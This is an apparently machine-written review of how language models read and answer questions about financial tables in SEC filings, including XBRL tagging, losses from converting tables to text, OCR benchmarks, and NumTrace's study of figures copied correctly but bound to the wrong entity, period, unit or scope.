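# Safety and reliability of AI systems analysing tables in finance and corporate reporting

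## Financial tables and how language models answer questions about them

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States submit their accounts each year on Form 10-K to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. A report that a company or investor must submit to a regulator is called a filing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now answer questions about the tables in these filings. A user gives the system a filing, or connects it to a store of them, and asks, for example, what a company spent on research last year. The system replies with a sentence containing a figure.

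Investment analysts use language models to pull numbers out of filings, and finance departments use AI tools in planning and forecasting. *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026), a survey by the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), an American auditors' body, found that 68% of US institutional investors make extensive or moderate use of AI in their research, 41% use it regularly on the filings themselves, and 33% mostly or completely trust its output. *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's institute of accountants (WICPA), reports that 86% of 431 finance leaders actively use AI tools, though "AI tools" covers much more than systems that answer questions about tables. Auditors are interested in using language models to compare figures across a long document. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,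 2025), a set of test problems based on real filings, gives the example of a corporation that reports total cash of $100 million in its summary while its detailed disclosures add up to $95 million.

### The three statements

Most of the numbers people ask about come from three tables. The income statement lists revenue and costs over a period and ends in net income, the profit after tax. The balance sheet lists what the company owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and what remains for the owners (equity) on a single date. The cash flow statement shows how much cash came in and went out over the period, grouped into operating, investing and financing activities.

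The income statement, cash flow statement and balance sheet are linked, as Apple's *Form 10-K* (2025) shows for the year that ended on 27 September 2025. Apple's net income was $112,010 million. The cash flow statement starts from that number and adds back expenses that used no cash, such as $11,698 million of depreciation and amortization. Operating activities brought in $111,482 million and investing activities $15,195 million, while financing activities, mostly share buybacks, used $120,686 million. Cash therefore rose by $5,991 million, from $29,943 million to $35,934 million, which is the cash figure at the top of the balance sheet. Net income also adds to equity, while dividends and buybacks reduce it.

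Accounting identities are relations that must hold between reported figures. The best known is assets = liabilities + equity, which for Apple in 2025 is 359,241 = 285,508 + 73,733. If the figures break an identity, something is wrong. Figures that satisfy it can still be the wrong ones, for example if they all come from last year's column instead of this year's.

Apple's income statement is the running example from here on. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026, in *VeriFin*) reprint it with more common row labels in a paper on checking model answers against filings. Amounts are in millions of US dollars, for fiscal years ending in September.

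| Common label | Apple's own label | 2025 | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | Total net sales | 416,161 | 391,035 | 383,285 |
| Cost of goods sold | Total cost of sales | 220,960 | 210,352 | 214,137 |
| Gross profit | Gross margin | 195,201 | 180,683 | 169,148 |
| Research and development | Research and development | 34,550 | 31,370 | 29,915 |
| Selling, general and administrative | Selling, general and administrative | 27,601 | 26,097 | 24,932 |
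| Total operating expenses | Total operating expenses | 62,151 | 57,467 | 54,847 |
| Operating income | Operating income | 133,050 | 123,216 | 114,301 |
| Nonoperating income (expense) | Other income/(expense), net | (321) | 269 | (565) |
| Income before taxes | Income before provision for income taxes | 132,729 | 123,485 | 113,736 |
| Income tax expense | Provision for income taxes | 20,719 | 29,749 | 16,741 |
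| Net income | Net income | 112,010 | 93,736 | 96,995 |

Hall and colleagues' reprint matches Apple's filing in every amount but not in every sign. It prints the nonoperating line as 321, 269 and 565, without the brackets accountants use for negative numbers. In the filing, the 2025 and 2023 figures, 321 and 565, are net expenses, and only the 2024 figure is income. Adding 321 to 2025 operating income gives 133,371, which is 642 too high. Subtracting it gives the 132,729 that Apple reports. The table above restores the brackets.

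### What a number needs besides its digits

To use the number 34,550, a reader has to know its entity, accounting concept, period, unit and scope, which together make up its binding. In Apple's filing, nearly every part of the binding is easy to get wrong.

A row label does not always identify what a figure measures. "Term debt" appears twice on Apple's balance sheet, once at 12,350 for debt due within a year and once at 78,328 for debt due later. Dividends are 15,413 in the statement of equity, which records dividends declared, and 15,421 in the cash flow statement, which records dividends paid. Fiscal years can also differ in length. Apple's fiscal 2023 had 53 weeks and the next two years had 52, so a growth rate from 2023 to 2024 compares a 53-week year with a 52-week one.

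Scale is the multiplier for the numbers in a table, such as thousands or millions. According to its heading, Apple's income statement is in millions, except for share counts, which are in thousands, and per-share amounts. In the same column, 14,948,500 therefore means about 14.9 billion shares, and 7.49 means $7.49 per share. Scope is easier to overlook. The figure 109,158 is Apple revenue for fiscal 2025 in millions of dollars, but it is the wrong answer to "What was Apple's revenue?" because it covers only services. Giving it as the answer is a "right number, wrong account" error, in which the digits match the source but the binding does not.

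### Tagged facts and declared sums

Regulators have a partial remedy for this. Companies attach machine-readable tags to their numbers in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), and a number with its tags is called an XBRL fact. *XBRL Essentials*, published by XBRL International, the body behind the standard, gives the example of a company's profit. The fact consists of the value (10 million), the concept ("Profit"), the unit (dollars), the period (2013) and the entity (Acme Inc.). Concepts come from a taxonomy, a published dictionary of accounting items. American companies use one for US-GAAP, the country's accounting rules, and may add their own items.

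XBRL uses axes to show the scope of a figure. A revenue figure can be tagged with a product, a country or a business unit, each of which is a member of an axis. According to the SEC's *XBRL Glossary of Terms* (2024), a fact with no such member applies to the whole company.

Tagged facts avoid some of the problems with printed cells described above. The SEC's *EDGAR XBRL Guide* (2024), staff instructions for companies preparing filings, forbids scale factors inside a fact, so "twenty thousand" must be entered as 20,000, not 20. Apple's 34,550 becomes 34,550,000,000, and a separate attribute with the value −6 records that the company rounded to millions. Each concept also has a period type, either "instant" for an amount on a date, such as cash, or "duration" for an amount over time, such as revenue. Opening and closing balances share one concept, and only the date distinguishes them. A company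 that writes "gross margin" should use the standard concept GrossProfit and attach its preferred wording as a label, so the two label columns in the table above can map to the same tags.

Companies also declare how their numbers add up. The calculation linkbase is the part of an XBRL filing that lists which items make up which subtotal, and with what sign. Each item x carries a weight w of +1 or −1, and the subtotal is

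total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Under the SEC's guidance, a company that shows two or more items and their total in a financial statement must declare how they are related. Gross margin is revenue minus cost of goods sold, so the cost has a weight of −1. With Apple's numbers, this gives 416,161 − 220,960 = 195,201. For Apple's operating expenses, both weights are +1, which gives 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151.

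The linkbase cannot express some of the relations that accounting uses. Ramanan and Warren, writing for XBRL International in 2023, note that calculation relationships work only between different concepts, and not across periods or across the members of an axis. A calculation relationship cannot express that opening cash plus the year's change equals closing cash, because the two balances are the same concept at different dates. It also cannot express that revenue split by product along an axis adds up to the total. Software may also raise a false warning when a report contains only some of the items in a sum.

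Tags state explicitly what each number represents, which is a large gain over a bare table, but they can also be wrong. People at the company choose them, and the SEC's staff describe each choice as a kind of management assertion. Wang and colleagues gathered 4,545 error messages about the XBRL filings of 372 companies between 2020 and 2024, all from the automatic rules of an industry data-quality committee.

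### From question to answer

In one question, Hall and colleagues asked models for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. They blanked out the subtotal in the table so that models had to compute it rather than copy it.

A 10-K is long, and many systems do not give the model all of it. They cut the document into passages and search for the useful ones, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Hall and colleagues' retriever turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scores each passage like this:

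score = similarity of meaning + λ × match with the row labels

The constant λ sets the weight given to an exact label match. Another model then reorders the best passages before they go to the answering model. The answering model has to match each number in the table to its row, column and heading, choose 34,550 and 27,601 from the 2025 column, add them, and state the result with its unit and scale. Each of these steps can fail in a different way.

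| Step | In the Apple question | Error that belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the passage | Locate the income statement | Evidence omission: the needed table never reaches the model |
| Read the table | Tie 34,550 to its row, year and scale | Misreading: a cell loses its heading, sign or scale |
| Select the inputs | Take both expense lines for 2025 | Wrong selection: a real figure for another item, period or scope |
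| Calculate | 34,550 + 27,601 | Calculation error: wrong formula or wrong arithmetic |
| Write the answer | "$62,151 million" | Misstatement: a figure, unit or claim that the earlier steps do not support |

The search can fail even when it finds the right page. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on SEC filings, distinguishes three failures: the system never retrieves the evidence, ranks it too low, or retrieves it along with so many partly relevant passages that the model relies on the wrong ones.

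Developers want to know which step failed because the repair depends on it. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) classifies an error as reasoning or calculation if the model had all the evidence but reached the wrong conclusion, and as omission if it missed a table, chart or footnote that the answer needed. In practice the steps interfere with one another. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a Gemini model that found certain prior-period figures every time when asked for one alone. When it had to fill in a whole table of indicators, it took numbers from the neighbouring column instead, such as the opening balance. The model could evidently find the right figures, but the longer task caused it to select the wrong ones.

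Arithmetic used to cause a large share of the mistakes, but most of these disappear when the model writes a short program and a computer runs it. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) compared the errors of a basic system and a rebuilt version on FinQA, a standard set of questions about company reports. Arithmetic errors fell from 208 to 25, while errors on questions that needed several tables went from 76 to 77. The remaining errors were mostly in finding and extracting data. *FinMMDocR* (2025), which tests models on financial documents with images, likewise attributed only 5 of 100 analysed errors to arithmetic, and the most common fault was misunderstanding the document.

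Shares of errors can be misleading. In the FinQA comparison, the number of errors involving several tables barely changed, but their share of the total roughly doubled because the arithmetic errors had gone. Studies also tend to assign each wrong answer one main cause, so when a model starts from the wrong page and also calculates badly, the count omits the calculation error.

### Hallucination and calculation error

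Researchers use "hallucination" more narrowly than the common usage, which often covers any wrong figure from a language model. They divide hallucinations by the source that the output conflicts with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts or misrepresents the material the model was given, as when a model given Apple's table misstates research and development as 35,540. An extrinsic hallucination occurs when the model answers from what it absorbed in training and conflicts with established facts about the world. For example, a model with no filing might give a figure that Apple never reported.

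Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FAITH* that intrinsic hallucinations matter more in work on filings, because financial data change quickly and are often private, so answers have to be judged against the document rather than general knowledge. They hide numbers in the text of annual reports and ask models to restore them from the tables. Some of the hidden numbers can be looked up directly, while others are growth rates, ratios or results of several operations. Errors in these calculated values also count as intrinsic hallucinations.

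That choice is defensible, since a wrong growth rate misrepresents the table, but it merges two faults with different remedies. A calculation error, in the narrower sense, starts from correct inputs and goes wrong in the formula or the arithmetic. For example, a model might read 34,550 and 27,601 correctly but add them to get 61,151 instead of 62,151. Running code would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't help if the model had misread 34,550 as 35,540. Wang and colleagues report separate rates for extraction and calculation errors, and *FinSAgent* (2026), a system for questions on SEC filings, likewise distinguishes fabricated numbers from correct data with wrong arithmetic. A "hallucination rate" from one study may therefore include mistakes that another study reports under a different name.

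### How a wrong figure spreads

Most people who ask for a number intend to use it. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, a law firm's digest of survey results, reports that 46% of investors regularly use AI for financial modelling and projections, where one figure is an input to the next.

Suppose an analyst asks for Apple's operating expenses in 2025 and the system returns $57,467 million, the total for 2024. The analyst's spreadsheet subtracts this from gross profit and shows operating income of $137,734 million instead of $133,050 million, an overstatement of 3.5%. If the analyst values the company at twenty times operating income, the valuation is about $94 billion too high. The spreadsheet's formulas all work, and the figure that caused the error is one Apple reported, but for the wrong year.

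Hall and colleagues see the main danger as a fluent answer that uses the wrong year, scale, sign or definition but remains plausible. They warn that people may struggle to notice or trace the error once it is in a valuation model, risk report or investment memo. Zhang and colleagues add automated reporting pipelines and investment algorithms, where the figure may pass through several programs before a person sees it. The memo includes the valuation, and perhaps the multiple, but seldom identifies the table cell the figure came from. To find the error, a reader has to work back from the memo to the spreadsheet and then to the filing, and notice that 57,467 is one column too far to the right.

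## Getting the table into the model without losing information

Before a language model can answer a question about a filing, software has to convert it into text or images the model accepts. A public company's filing may exist as tagged XBRL data, HTML or a PDF, and older documents may exist only as scans. Private funds and finance departments mostly use spreadsheets. For a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) software first identifies the letters and digits. Software then writes the tables out as text, often cuts the document into passages, and searches those passages when a user asks a question.

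Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) describe a converter in *NumTrace*, a set of 540 questions about American filings. The converter writes each table cell as a row label, a column header and a number, and keeps each table in one passage. Apple's research spending would come out as "Research and development | 2025: 34,550". This ties the number to its row and year but leaves out the unit, "in millions", which reaches the model only if the table's heading is in the same passage.

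### What conversion removes

Accountants often merge cells to put one heading over several columns. Comma-separated text (CSV), which writes each row as a line of values, cannot express a merged cell. Neither can Markdown, a light text format that models handle well, as Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) point out in *LTEM*. In *FinSheet-Bench*, Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) converted workbooks to CSV with a common program that keeps the text of a merged block in its top-left cell and leaves the other cells blank. One of their files has two "Date" columns, one under a heading for the purchase of a company and the other under a heading for its sale. The same file gives each fund's name in a tall merged cell beside all the companies in the fund, so after conversion the name appears only beside the first company.

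Some software seems to do the opposite and copy a merged cell's value into every position it covers. That would explain why an open-source conversion of Apple's 10-K, *Item 8. Financial Statements and Supplementary Data*, lists each year's gross margin twice: 195,201, 195,201, 180,683, 180,683, 169,148, 169,148. A program that expects one number per year would mistake the second number, which is still the 2025 figure, for the 2024 figure.

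CSV also drops bold type, borders and cell colours. In a fund's spreadsheet these show which rows are subtotals and where one fund ends and the next begins.

Scale is easy to lose because a table usually gives it only once. Form 13F, the quarterly list of shareholdings that large investment managers file, is harder still because the unit depends on the filing date. Values are in thousands of dollars in filings made before 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on. Zhu and colleagues' converter writes each holding on its own line without a unit. A value of 500,000 could mean $500 million or $500,000, and interpreting it correctly requires both the filing date and the rule.

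Footnotes can end up far from the figures they qualify. In Apple's table of sales by category, a "(1)" after "Services" points to a note explaining that the figure includes part of the price of certain products. If the note ends up in a different passage from the table, the model gets the Services figure, 109,158, without the explanation. Accountants also write negative numbers in brackets, so "(1)" can be misread as minus one. A converter that turns bracketed numbers into negatives must not convert these markers.

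A table that continues onto a second page may not repeat its headings there, and splitting a document into passages can also separate figures from their headings. If software split Apple's balance sheet just above the second "Term debt" line, the new passage would start with 78,328 but lack the date and the heading that identifies this debt as non-current.

### How 321 lost its brackets

Hall and colleagues left out the brackets around 321, the nonoperating expense for 2025, when they reprinted Apple's income statement. The error can be detected from the next line, where income before taxes is lower than operating income. They describe the reprint as a compact reorganisation of the filing's table that preserves all line items and reporting periods. It does preserve these, along with every digit, so the missing brackets are hard to notice.

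Converting a table to plain text can turn a negative number into a positive one. In Apple's results announcement on Business Wire, a press-release service, the conversion puts "(321" in one cell and the closing bracket in the next. Software that expects numbers may strip the unmatched opening bracket and discard the cell that contains only ")", leaving a positive 321. The sign cannot be recovered from the row label, because the same row shows income of 377 for the final quarter and an expense of 321 for the year.

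### Reading scans and page images

*MultiFinBen* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) includes an early test of page reading in finance. Models had to turn page images into HTML, using 7,961 examples from American filings and 13,845 from Peruvian regulatory documents in Spanish. The score measured how many words the output shared with a reference text. GPT-4o did best, scoring 21.4 out of 100 in English and 78.6 in Spanish.

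These scores are hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues matched each English page to a piece of the filing's HTML by similarity of meaning, so the reference may not cover the same text as the page. For the Spanish pages, the reference text itself came from OCR. GPT-4o later scored 90.4 on the same measure in a different test with mostly American documents, which suggests that the references partly explain the 21.4. *MultiFinBen* also includes 450 questions about images of tables. Qwen2.5-Omni had the best score on these, 74.9%, although it scored zero on both transcription tasks.

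Word overlap is also the wrong measure here, since a lost bracket or decimal point barely affects it. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian et al., 2025) scores individual facts instead. Annotators marked 9,481 facts on 859 pages: numbers, dates, currency and scale words, names of reporting entities, and accounting terms. A system has to reproduce each fact exactly and in the right context, so "(1,200)" copied as "1,200" counts as an error.

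The 13 systems tested preserved between 65.7% and 97.2% of the facts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the best. Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick were almost equal in word overlap, at 98.1 and 98.0, but Qwen preserved 89.7% of the facts and Llama 96.9%. MinerU2.5, an OCR system, preserved 98.8% of the numbers but only 54.1% of the currency and scale words, so a user often could not tell whether a number was in dollars or in millions.

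Even a low error rate per fact can leave mistakes on many pages. Financial experts reviewed 306 transcriptions from six of the systems. Llama 4 Maverick did best, but still got at least one marked fact wrong on 15.7% of pages, and GPT-5 did so on 58%. Pages that mix text and tables were the hardest. The OCR systems tended to repeat the same mistakes, such as "transfessor" for "transferor", which a reviewer can learn to spot. Weaker general models sometimes finished a sentence with words from a similar sentence they had already seen, and the result reads smoothly.

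Only 44 of the test's 859 pages come from formal financial statements, while 637 come from legal documents such as credit agreements. The test also treats each page separately, so it does not measure how models handle tables that continue onto the next page. A language model, known as an LLM judge, checked whether the tested models' answers were correct. After He and colleagues adjusted its instructions, the judge agreed with a human expert on 95% of sampled documents.

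### Complex spreadsheets

Spreadsheets need no OCR, and their cells normally store negative numbers with a minus sign even when the screen shows brackets. Their layout causes more trouble. Private equity funds, for example, send investors portfolio workbooks with no standard format. Ravnik and colleagues took the layouts of eight real workbooks, filled them with invented data, and made two altered versions of each, giving 24 files. They gave each file as CSV text to ten model configurations and asked each configuration about 500 questions.

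Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 82.4% of answers correct. On the largest file, with 152 companies in eight funds, all ten configurations averaged 48.6%. The marking accepted many numerical answers that were up to 5% off, so the share of exactly correct answers may be lower.

The three best models found single values and other simple facts 93.6% of the time but correctly counted each fund's companies or unsold investments only 66.7% of the time. Counting takes little arithmetic, but the model has to identify where each fund begins and ends, and the conversion had removed the colours and borders that show this.

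It is less clear which layouts do the most harm. Accuracy on one file fell from 69.5% to 55.2% after Ravnik and colleagues moved the fund names from their own column to separate rows, which they suggest was the likely cause. But another version of the same file with the same change scored 86.2%, the highest of all 24. That version also had a row of averages under each fund, which may have made the boundaries between funds clearer. Each file had only about 20 questions, so comparisons between individual files are weak evidence.

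The study used only CSV, so its results cannot separate errors caused by conversion from those caused by poor reasoning. Ravnik and colleagues suspect that reasoning caused more of the errors, since the models also did badly at sorting and calculating medians. The models date from February 2026 or earlier, and their successors are stronger. A stronger model may work out a missing minus sign from the subtotals, but it still cannot read a cell colour that the converter deleted.

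### When the search misses the evidence

A large collection of filings does not fit into a model's input, though a single workbook usually does. *NumTrace* has 2,163 documents, which its software cuts into 41,726 passages. The model writes up to six search queries, and each returns five passages, so it receives at most 30. The search ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

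Zhu and colleagues measured how often retrieving passages with template-based queries finds all the evidence needed to answer a question. Six queries, each returning five passages, found all the evidence for 57% of the 512 questions the researchers could score, but for only 10% of questions about a manager's three largest holdings.

A search can look for one named holding by its name, but it has no name to look for when the question is about the three largest, because their names are the answer and no word in a row marks a holding as one of the largest. Fetching the manager's whole list and sorting it with code would be more reliable. Zhu and colleagues attribute some of the errors on Form 13F to missing evidence, although most of the failing figures in their test were copied correctly but had the wrong binding.

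Better conversion helps with large collections, but only to a degree. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, many of them scans. Leading AI agents, which search the files and use tools on their own, answered 34.1% of the questions correctly on average. Giving agents a structured version of the documents raised their scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms. On a score of 34.1%, that would be about five and a half points, so agents would still get most of the questions wrong. Databricks sells the software that produced the structured version, so an independent test would be useful.

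### Choosing a format

The cost of each format depends on how many tokens it uses. Tokens are the fragments of words and numbers that make up a model's input.

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged XBRL data | Each number comes with its concept, period, unit and sign | Many tables have no tags, and some tags are wrong |
| HTML | Can express merged and multilevel headings | Uses more tokens than Markdown |
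| Markdown or CSV | Short and widely supported | Flattens merged headings |
| Page image | Keeps position, bold type and colour | Often uses many tokens; large tables blur |
| Spreadsheet file, opened by code | Keeps formulas, merged cells and formatting | The system needs tools and has to work out the layout |
| Whole document | No search that could miss a table | Expensive, and often too long for large collections |
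| Retrieved passages | Works with thousands of documents | The needed table may be missing |

For the main statements of American companies, tagged data are the best starting point because they avoid most of the losses described above. However, their coverage is limited. The SEC's Company Facts service, which Zhu and colleagues used for their reference answers, provides only facts that apply to the whole company, so it would include Apple's total revenue but not the 109,158 for services. The tables of executives' deferred pay in *NumTrace* are mostly untagged. The models in that test read plain text, so the test does not show whether tags would have improved their answers.

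Studies differ on whether HTML is worth its extra tokens. In *TableEval* (2025), three models scored about two points higher with HTML than with Markdown and were about twice as good at detecting merged cells. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) found that Markdown used 8–17% fewer tokens than HTML on documents with many tables, while its accuracy ranged from 0.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher. The difference may come from the questions, since most of the gain in *TableEval* was on questions about a table's structure. Analysts usually ask for values. Markdown should be enough for a simple table like Apple's income statement, but HTML is safer when a heading spans several columns.

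Kim and colleagues propose a version of Markdown with extra marks for merged cells and heading levels. Across five models and 1,089 synthetic tables, accuracy was about the same as with HTML, and the format gave a better balance between accuracy and token use.

Images preserve a table's layout, but models often read them less accurately than text. *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications tables, gave two models the same tables as images and as JSON, a structured text format. One model's score rose from 53.8% with images to 77.6% with JSON, and the other's rose from 77.2% to 85.4%. The images used 13 times as many tokens. *RealHiTBench* (2025) found that very large tables became blurred or did not fit in the image, but that an image helped when the model also had the text.

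Compressed images may change this comparison. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* tests a method that shrinks table images to 64 tokens. On long financial documents with Qwen 3.5-9B, the method scored 8.5 points higher than Markdown and used 23% fewer tokens. Markdown was more accurate with some other models.

### Checks that expose a bad reading

Software can easily check whether it read a table correctly by adding up the items and comparing the result with the subtotal printed in the filing. Some errors produce a recognisable difference between the two, but others need a different check, as these examples from Apple's 2025 figures show.

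| Fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 321 has lost its brackets | Operating income plus nonoperating item, against income before taxes | 642 too high, exactly twice 321 |
| 34,550 has become 35,540 | Sum of the two expense lines, against total operating expenses | 990 too high; swapped digits give a multiple of 9 |
| "In millions" and "in thousands" are missing | Net income divided by shares, against earnings per share | About 0.0075 instead of 7.49 |
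| The 2024 and 2025 columns have changed places | Growth in research spending, against the 10% Apple reports | A fall of 9% instead of a rise of 10% |

Checking subtotals cannot detect the last two faults, because the sums still add up when every dollar amount has the wrong scale or a whole column has the wrong year. The check has to use a number from outside the sum, such as earnings per share or a growth rate in the text.

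Rounding makes small errors harder to find. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) planted errors in companies' financial statements and asked models to detect them. One model found all of them when the figures were exact, but only 79% when they were rounded. A converter should therefore preserve every digit printed in the filing.

The figures in a table can add up even when some were misread, because two errors can cancel out, or software may have changed a doubtful digit to make the total fit. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) recommends recording the results of arithmetic checks separately from the reading. For each figure, the system would store the exact printed text, such as "(480,000.00)", its position on the page, and the signed number derived from it. A reviewer could then see whether the software misread the digits, misinterpreted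 the brackets or chose the wrong column. Lonkar reports no experiment with this proposal.

Missing passages need a separate check, because the rows that were retrieved may all be correct. Form 13F, for example, has a summary page that gives the number of holdings and their total value. A system asked for the three largest holdings can count the rows it has retrieved, add up their values, and compare both figures with that page before answering. If rows are missing, they may include one of the largest holdings.

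## Picking the right figure from the filing

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reported that the Point72 group of investment firms held 256 shares in the video-game publisher Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. The model copied this number exactly from a Form 13F holdings report, but it is the holding of only one firm in the group. The group reported 2,854,645 shares through three firms, about 11,000 times as many.

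Zhu and colleagues found this answer when they ran NumTrace in October 2026. It is a "right number, wrong account" error. Errors of this kind made up most of the faulty figures from all three models they tested.

The question clearly asked for the shares in Point72's own reports together with those of any affiliated managers that file part of its holdings. In the log of the run, the mistake first appeared when the model picked lines to quote from the filings, before any calculation. The model quoted one firm's row and treated it as the group's. A reader who follows the citation finds 256 in the row for Take-Two and has little reason to look further.

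### The five parts of a binding

A binding consists of an entity, a concept, a period, a unit and a scope, and the models in NumTrace made mistakes on all five.

The entity is the company or investment manager that the number describes. The 256 shares belong to one member firm, but the question was about the Point72 group.

The concept is the accounting item a figure reports. One question asked how much of ExxonMobil's debt was due within a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered $4,892 million, which is only the long-term debt due within a year. The correct total is $4,955 million, because ExxonMobil also owed $63 million in bank loans. GPT-6 Astra gave the same figure as Claude but correctly labelled it as long-term debt, so its statement was true but didn't answer the question. XBRL has separate tags for the total and the long-term portion, but their names in plain text are easy to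 confuse.

The period is the date or stretch of time that a number covers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave $7,832 million as the part of Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year, as of the end of fiscal 2026. That figure comes from the first-quarter report. The year-end figure was $9,227 million.

The unit includes the currency and the scale. A JPMorgan table of executives' deferred pay gives amounts in dollars, but Claude read one column as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into $0.54 million.

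A figure's scope is how much of the business or group it covers. Claude reported that the Prudential group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, but that was the holding of one member, Jennison Associates. The group total is 28,526,203. Zhu and colleagues treat the Point72 mistake as a failure of both entity and scope, since one member's holding has a different owner from the group total and covers less.

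### How NumTrace scores a number

Of the 540 questions in NumTrace, 120 concern the ordinary financial statements of 30 large American companies, including their debt, earnings per share and fourth-quarter results. Another 200 concern deferred compensation, which is pay that executives agree to receive later. Companies disclose it in the proxy statement they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. The other 220 concern holdings reported on Form 13F.

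Each model worked through the same four steps. It wrote search queries, quoted the lines it needed, chose a scale and a formula for each answer, and wrote a short report with citations. A program carried out the searches and the arithmetic. Another program then extracted the numbers from the report and gave each one three separate verdicts:

- **Value:** do the digits match the cited source, and is any arithmetic correct?
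- **Binding:** does the number refer to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the answer gives it?
- **Support:** is the cited source authoritative and current, and does it back both the number and its binding?

The 256 shares pass the value check but fail the binding and support checks. Scale is part of the binding, so the value check ignores it and also passes "$0.54 million" for $542.

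A number counts as "right number, wrong account" if it passes on value and fails on binding. Let Vᵢ be 1 if number i passes on value and 0 if it fails, and let Bᵢ be the same for binding. With N scored numbers, the error rate is

r = (1/N) × [V₁(1 − B₁) + V₂(1 − B₂) + … + Vₙ(1 − Bₙ)]

Each term is 1 only when V is 1 and B is 0. For Claude, 90 of 1,454 scored numbers meet this condition, so r = 6.2%.

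The two pass rates alone do not determine r. Suppose 90 of 100 numbers pass on value and 90 pass on binding. If the same ten numbers fail both checks, r is 0%. If ten numbers fail only on value and ten others fail only on binding, r is 10%. The scoring program therefore has to keep both results for every number.

### Ordinary statements and group holdings

The table gives "right number, wrong account" errors as a share of each model's scored numbers, except in the last row, where they are a share of the numbers that failed at least one of the three checks.

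| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All questions | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Ordinary financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Executives' deferred pay | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Form 13F, all questions | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| Form 13F, group totals only | 51.5% | 58.1% | 57.0% |
| Share of failing numbers | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

Claude and GPT-6 Astra rarely picked the wrong figure from ordinary statements. They also did well on deferred pay, although those tables mostly have no XBRL tags, and on some Form 13F questions. When a question asked for one manager's position in one company, every number the program scored for Claude and GPT-6 Astra was bound to the right figure in the filing, as were 87.8% of DeepSeek's.

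Group totals are much harder. They account for 11% of the questions but 172 of the 394 "right number, wrong account" errors. In half of those 172 cases, the model gave one firm's own position as the total for the group.

The form's layout helps explain why. Each row belongs to the firm that filed it, and a separate column lists, by number, other managers that share the position. Under the form's instructions, a member's row counts towards the group only if one of those numbers refers to the group's main filer or to a manager on its list. A model therefore has to find several reports, match the numbers to managers and add up the right rows. The first firm's row alone looks like a complete and plausible answer, and in 24 of the 60 group questions it is correct because no other member's rows count in that quarter.

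In the test, the models gave a partial holding as the group total. The search probably missed some members' reports, and the test cannot show how often a model had all the rows but misunderstood them.

The share of failing numbers depends partly on how Zhu and colleagues define the error, which also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. One question was about the three largest positions of Jefferies Financial Group and how their values had changed over a quarter. DeepSeek subtracted two values correctly and reported a rise of $243.54 million. Both values were for Alphabet shares, but the largest position was an S&P 500 index fund, and its value had risen by $70.7 million. The answer was wrong, but the model had not mislabelled a copied number.

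In some errors, the only fault is that a correctly calculated result differs from the reference answer. Without these errors, the share falls to 72% of the remaining failing numbers for Claude, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 54% for DeepSeek. A financial analyst who checked a sample against the filings also classed 131 of 152 failing numbers as "right number, wrong account".

The analyst's review suggests that the results for group totals are, if anything, too favourable. The scoring program passed 14 of the sampled group figures on binding, but the analyst judged 11 of them wrong. The program failed the other 59, and the analyst judged only one of those correct.

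### How far the NumTrace results reach

The group results rest on only nine usable groups. After allowing for this, Zhu and colleagues estimated that somewhere between 29% and 68% of Claude's group figures had the right binding. Group totals are clearly difficult, but the test cannot show which model handles them best.

All three models used the same fixed search and had no web access or tools of their own, so a system that can fetch complete lists of holdings might do much better. Each model answered every question only once, so the results do not show how much its answers vary from run to run.

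Claude declined to give about 17% of the requested items and GPT-6 Astra about 18%, while DeepSeek declined only 3%. A model that leaves out difficult items has fewer chances to make a mistake, so the error rates alone do not rank the models fairly.

Some reference answers also depend on conventions. Of the 216 rules behind them, 22 follow an outside authority, such as the instructions for Form 13F. Zhu and colleagues chose the other 194 themselves. For example, the XBRL definition does not settle whether long-term debt includes the part due within a year, but they include it for nine of the twelve questions about long-term debt. An analyst who excludes it could consider a different answer correct. The scoring program also makes mistakes, even after corrections that considerably raised Claude's pass rate on binding.

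A figure can even match the reference answer and still have the wrong binding. Asked what share of their salary Apple's executives could defer according to the proxy statement for fiscal 2022, a model took the 50% limit from the statement for fiscal 2024. The answer was correct only because the limit was the same in both years, so comparing it with the reference answer would not have revealed the mistake. The test found 37 errors of this kind, mostly wrong periods in questions about deferred pay.

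### A count of 190 wrong answers

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied longer analyses by AI agents that search for data and use tools. They took 357 recorded runs from a public dataset by the company Snorkel. The dataset labels 190 of the final answers as wrong, and the researchers sorted these by the earliest cause of the error as groundwork for a checking program.

| Main cause | Answers | Share |
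|---|---:|---:|
| Source: missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Definition or method: wrong metric, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Comparability: entities, units, metrics or bases that do not match | 8 | 4.2% |
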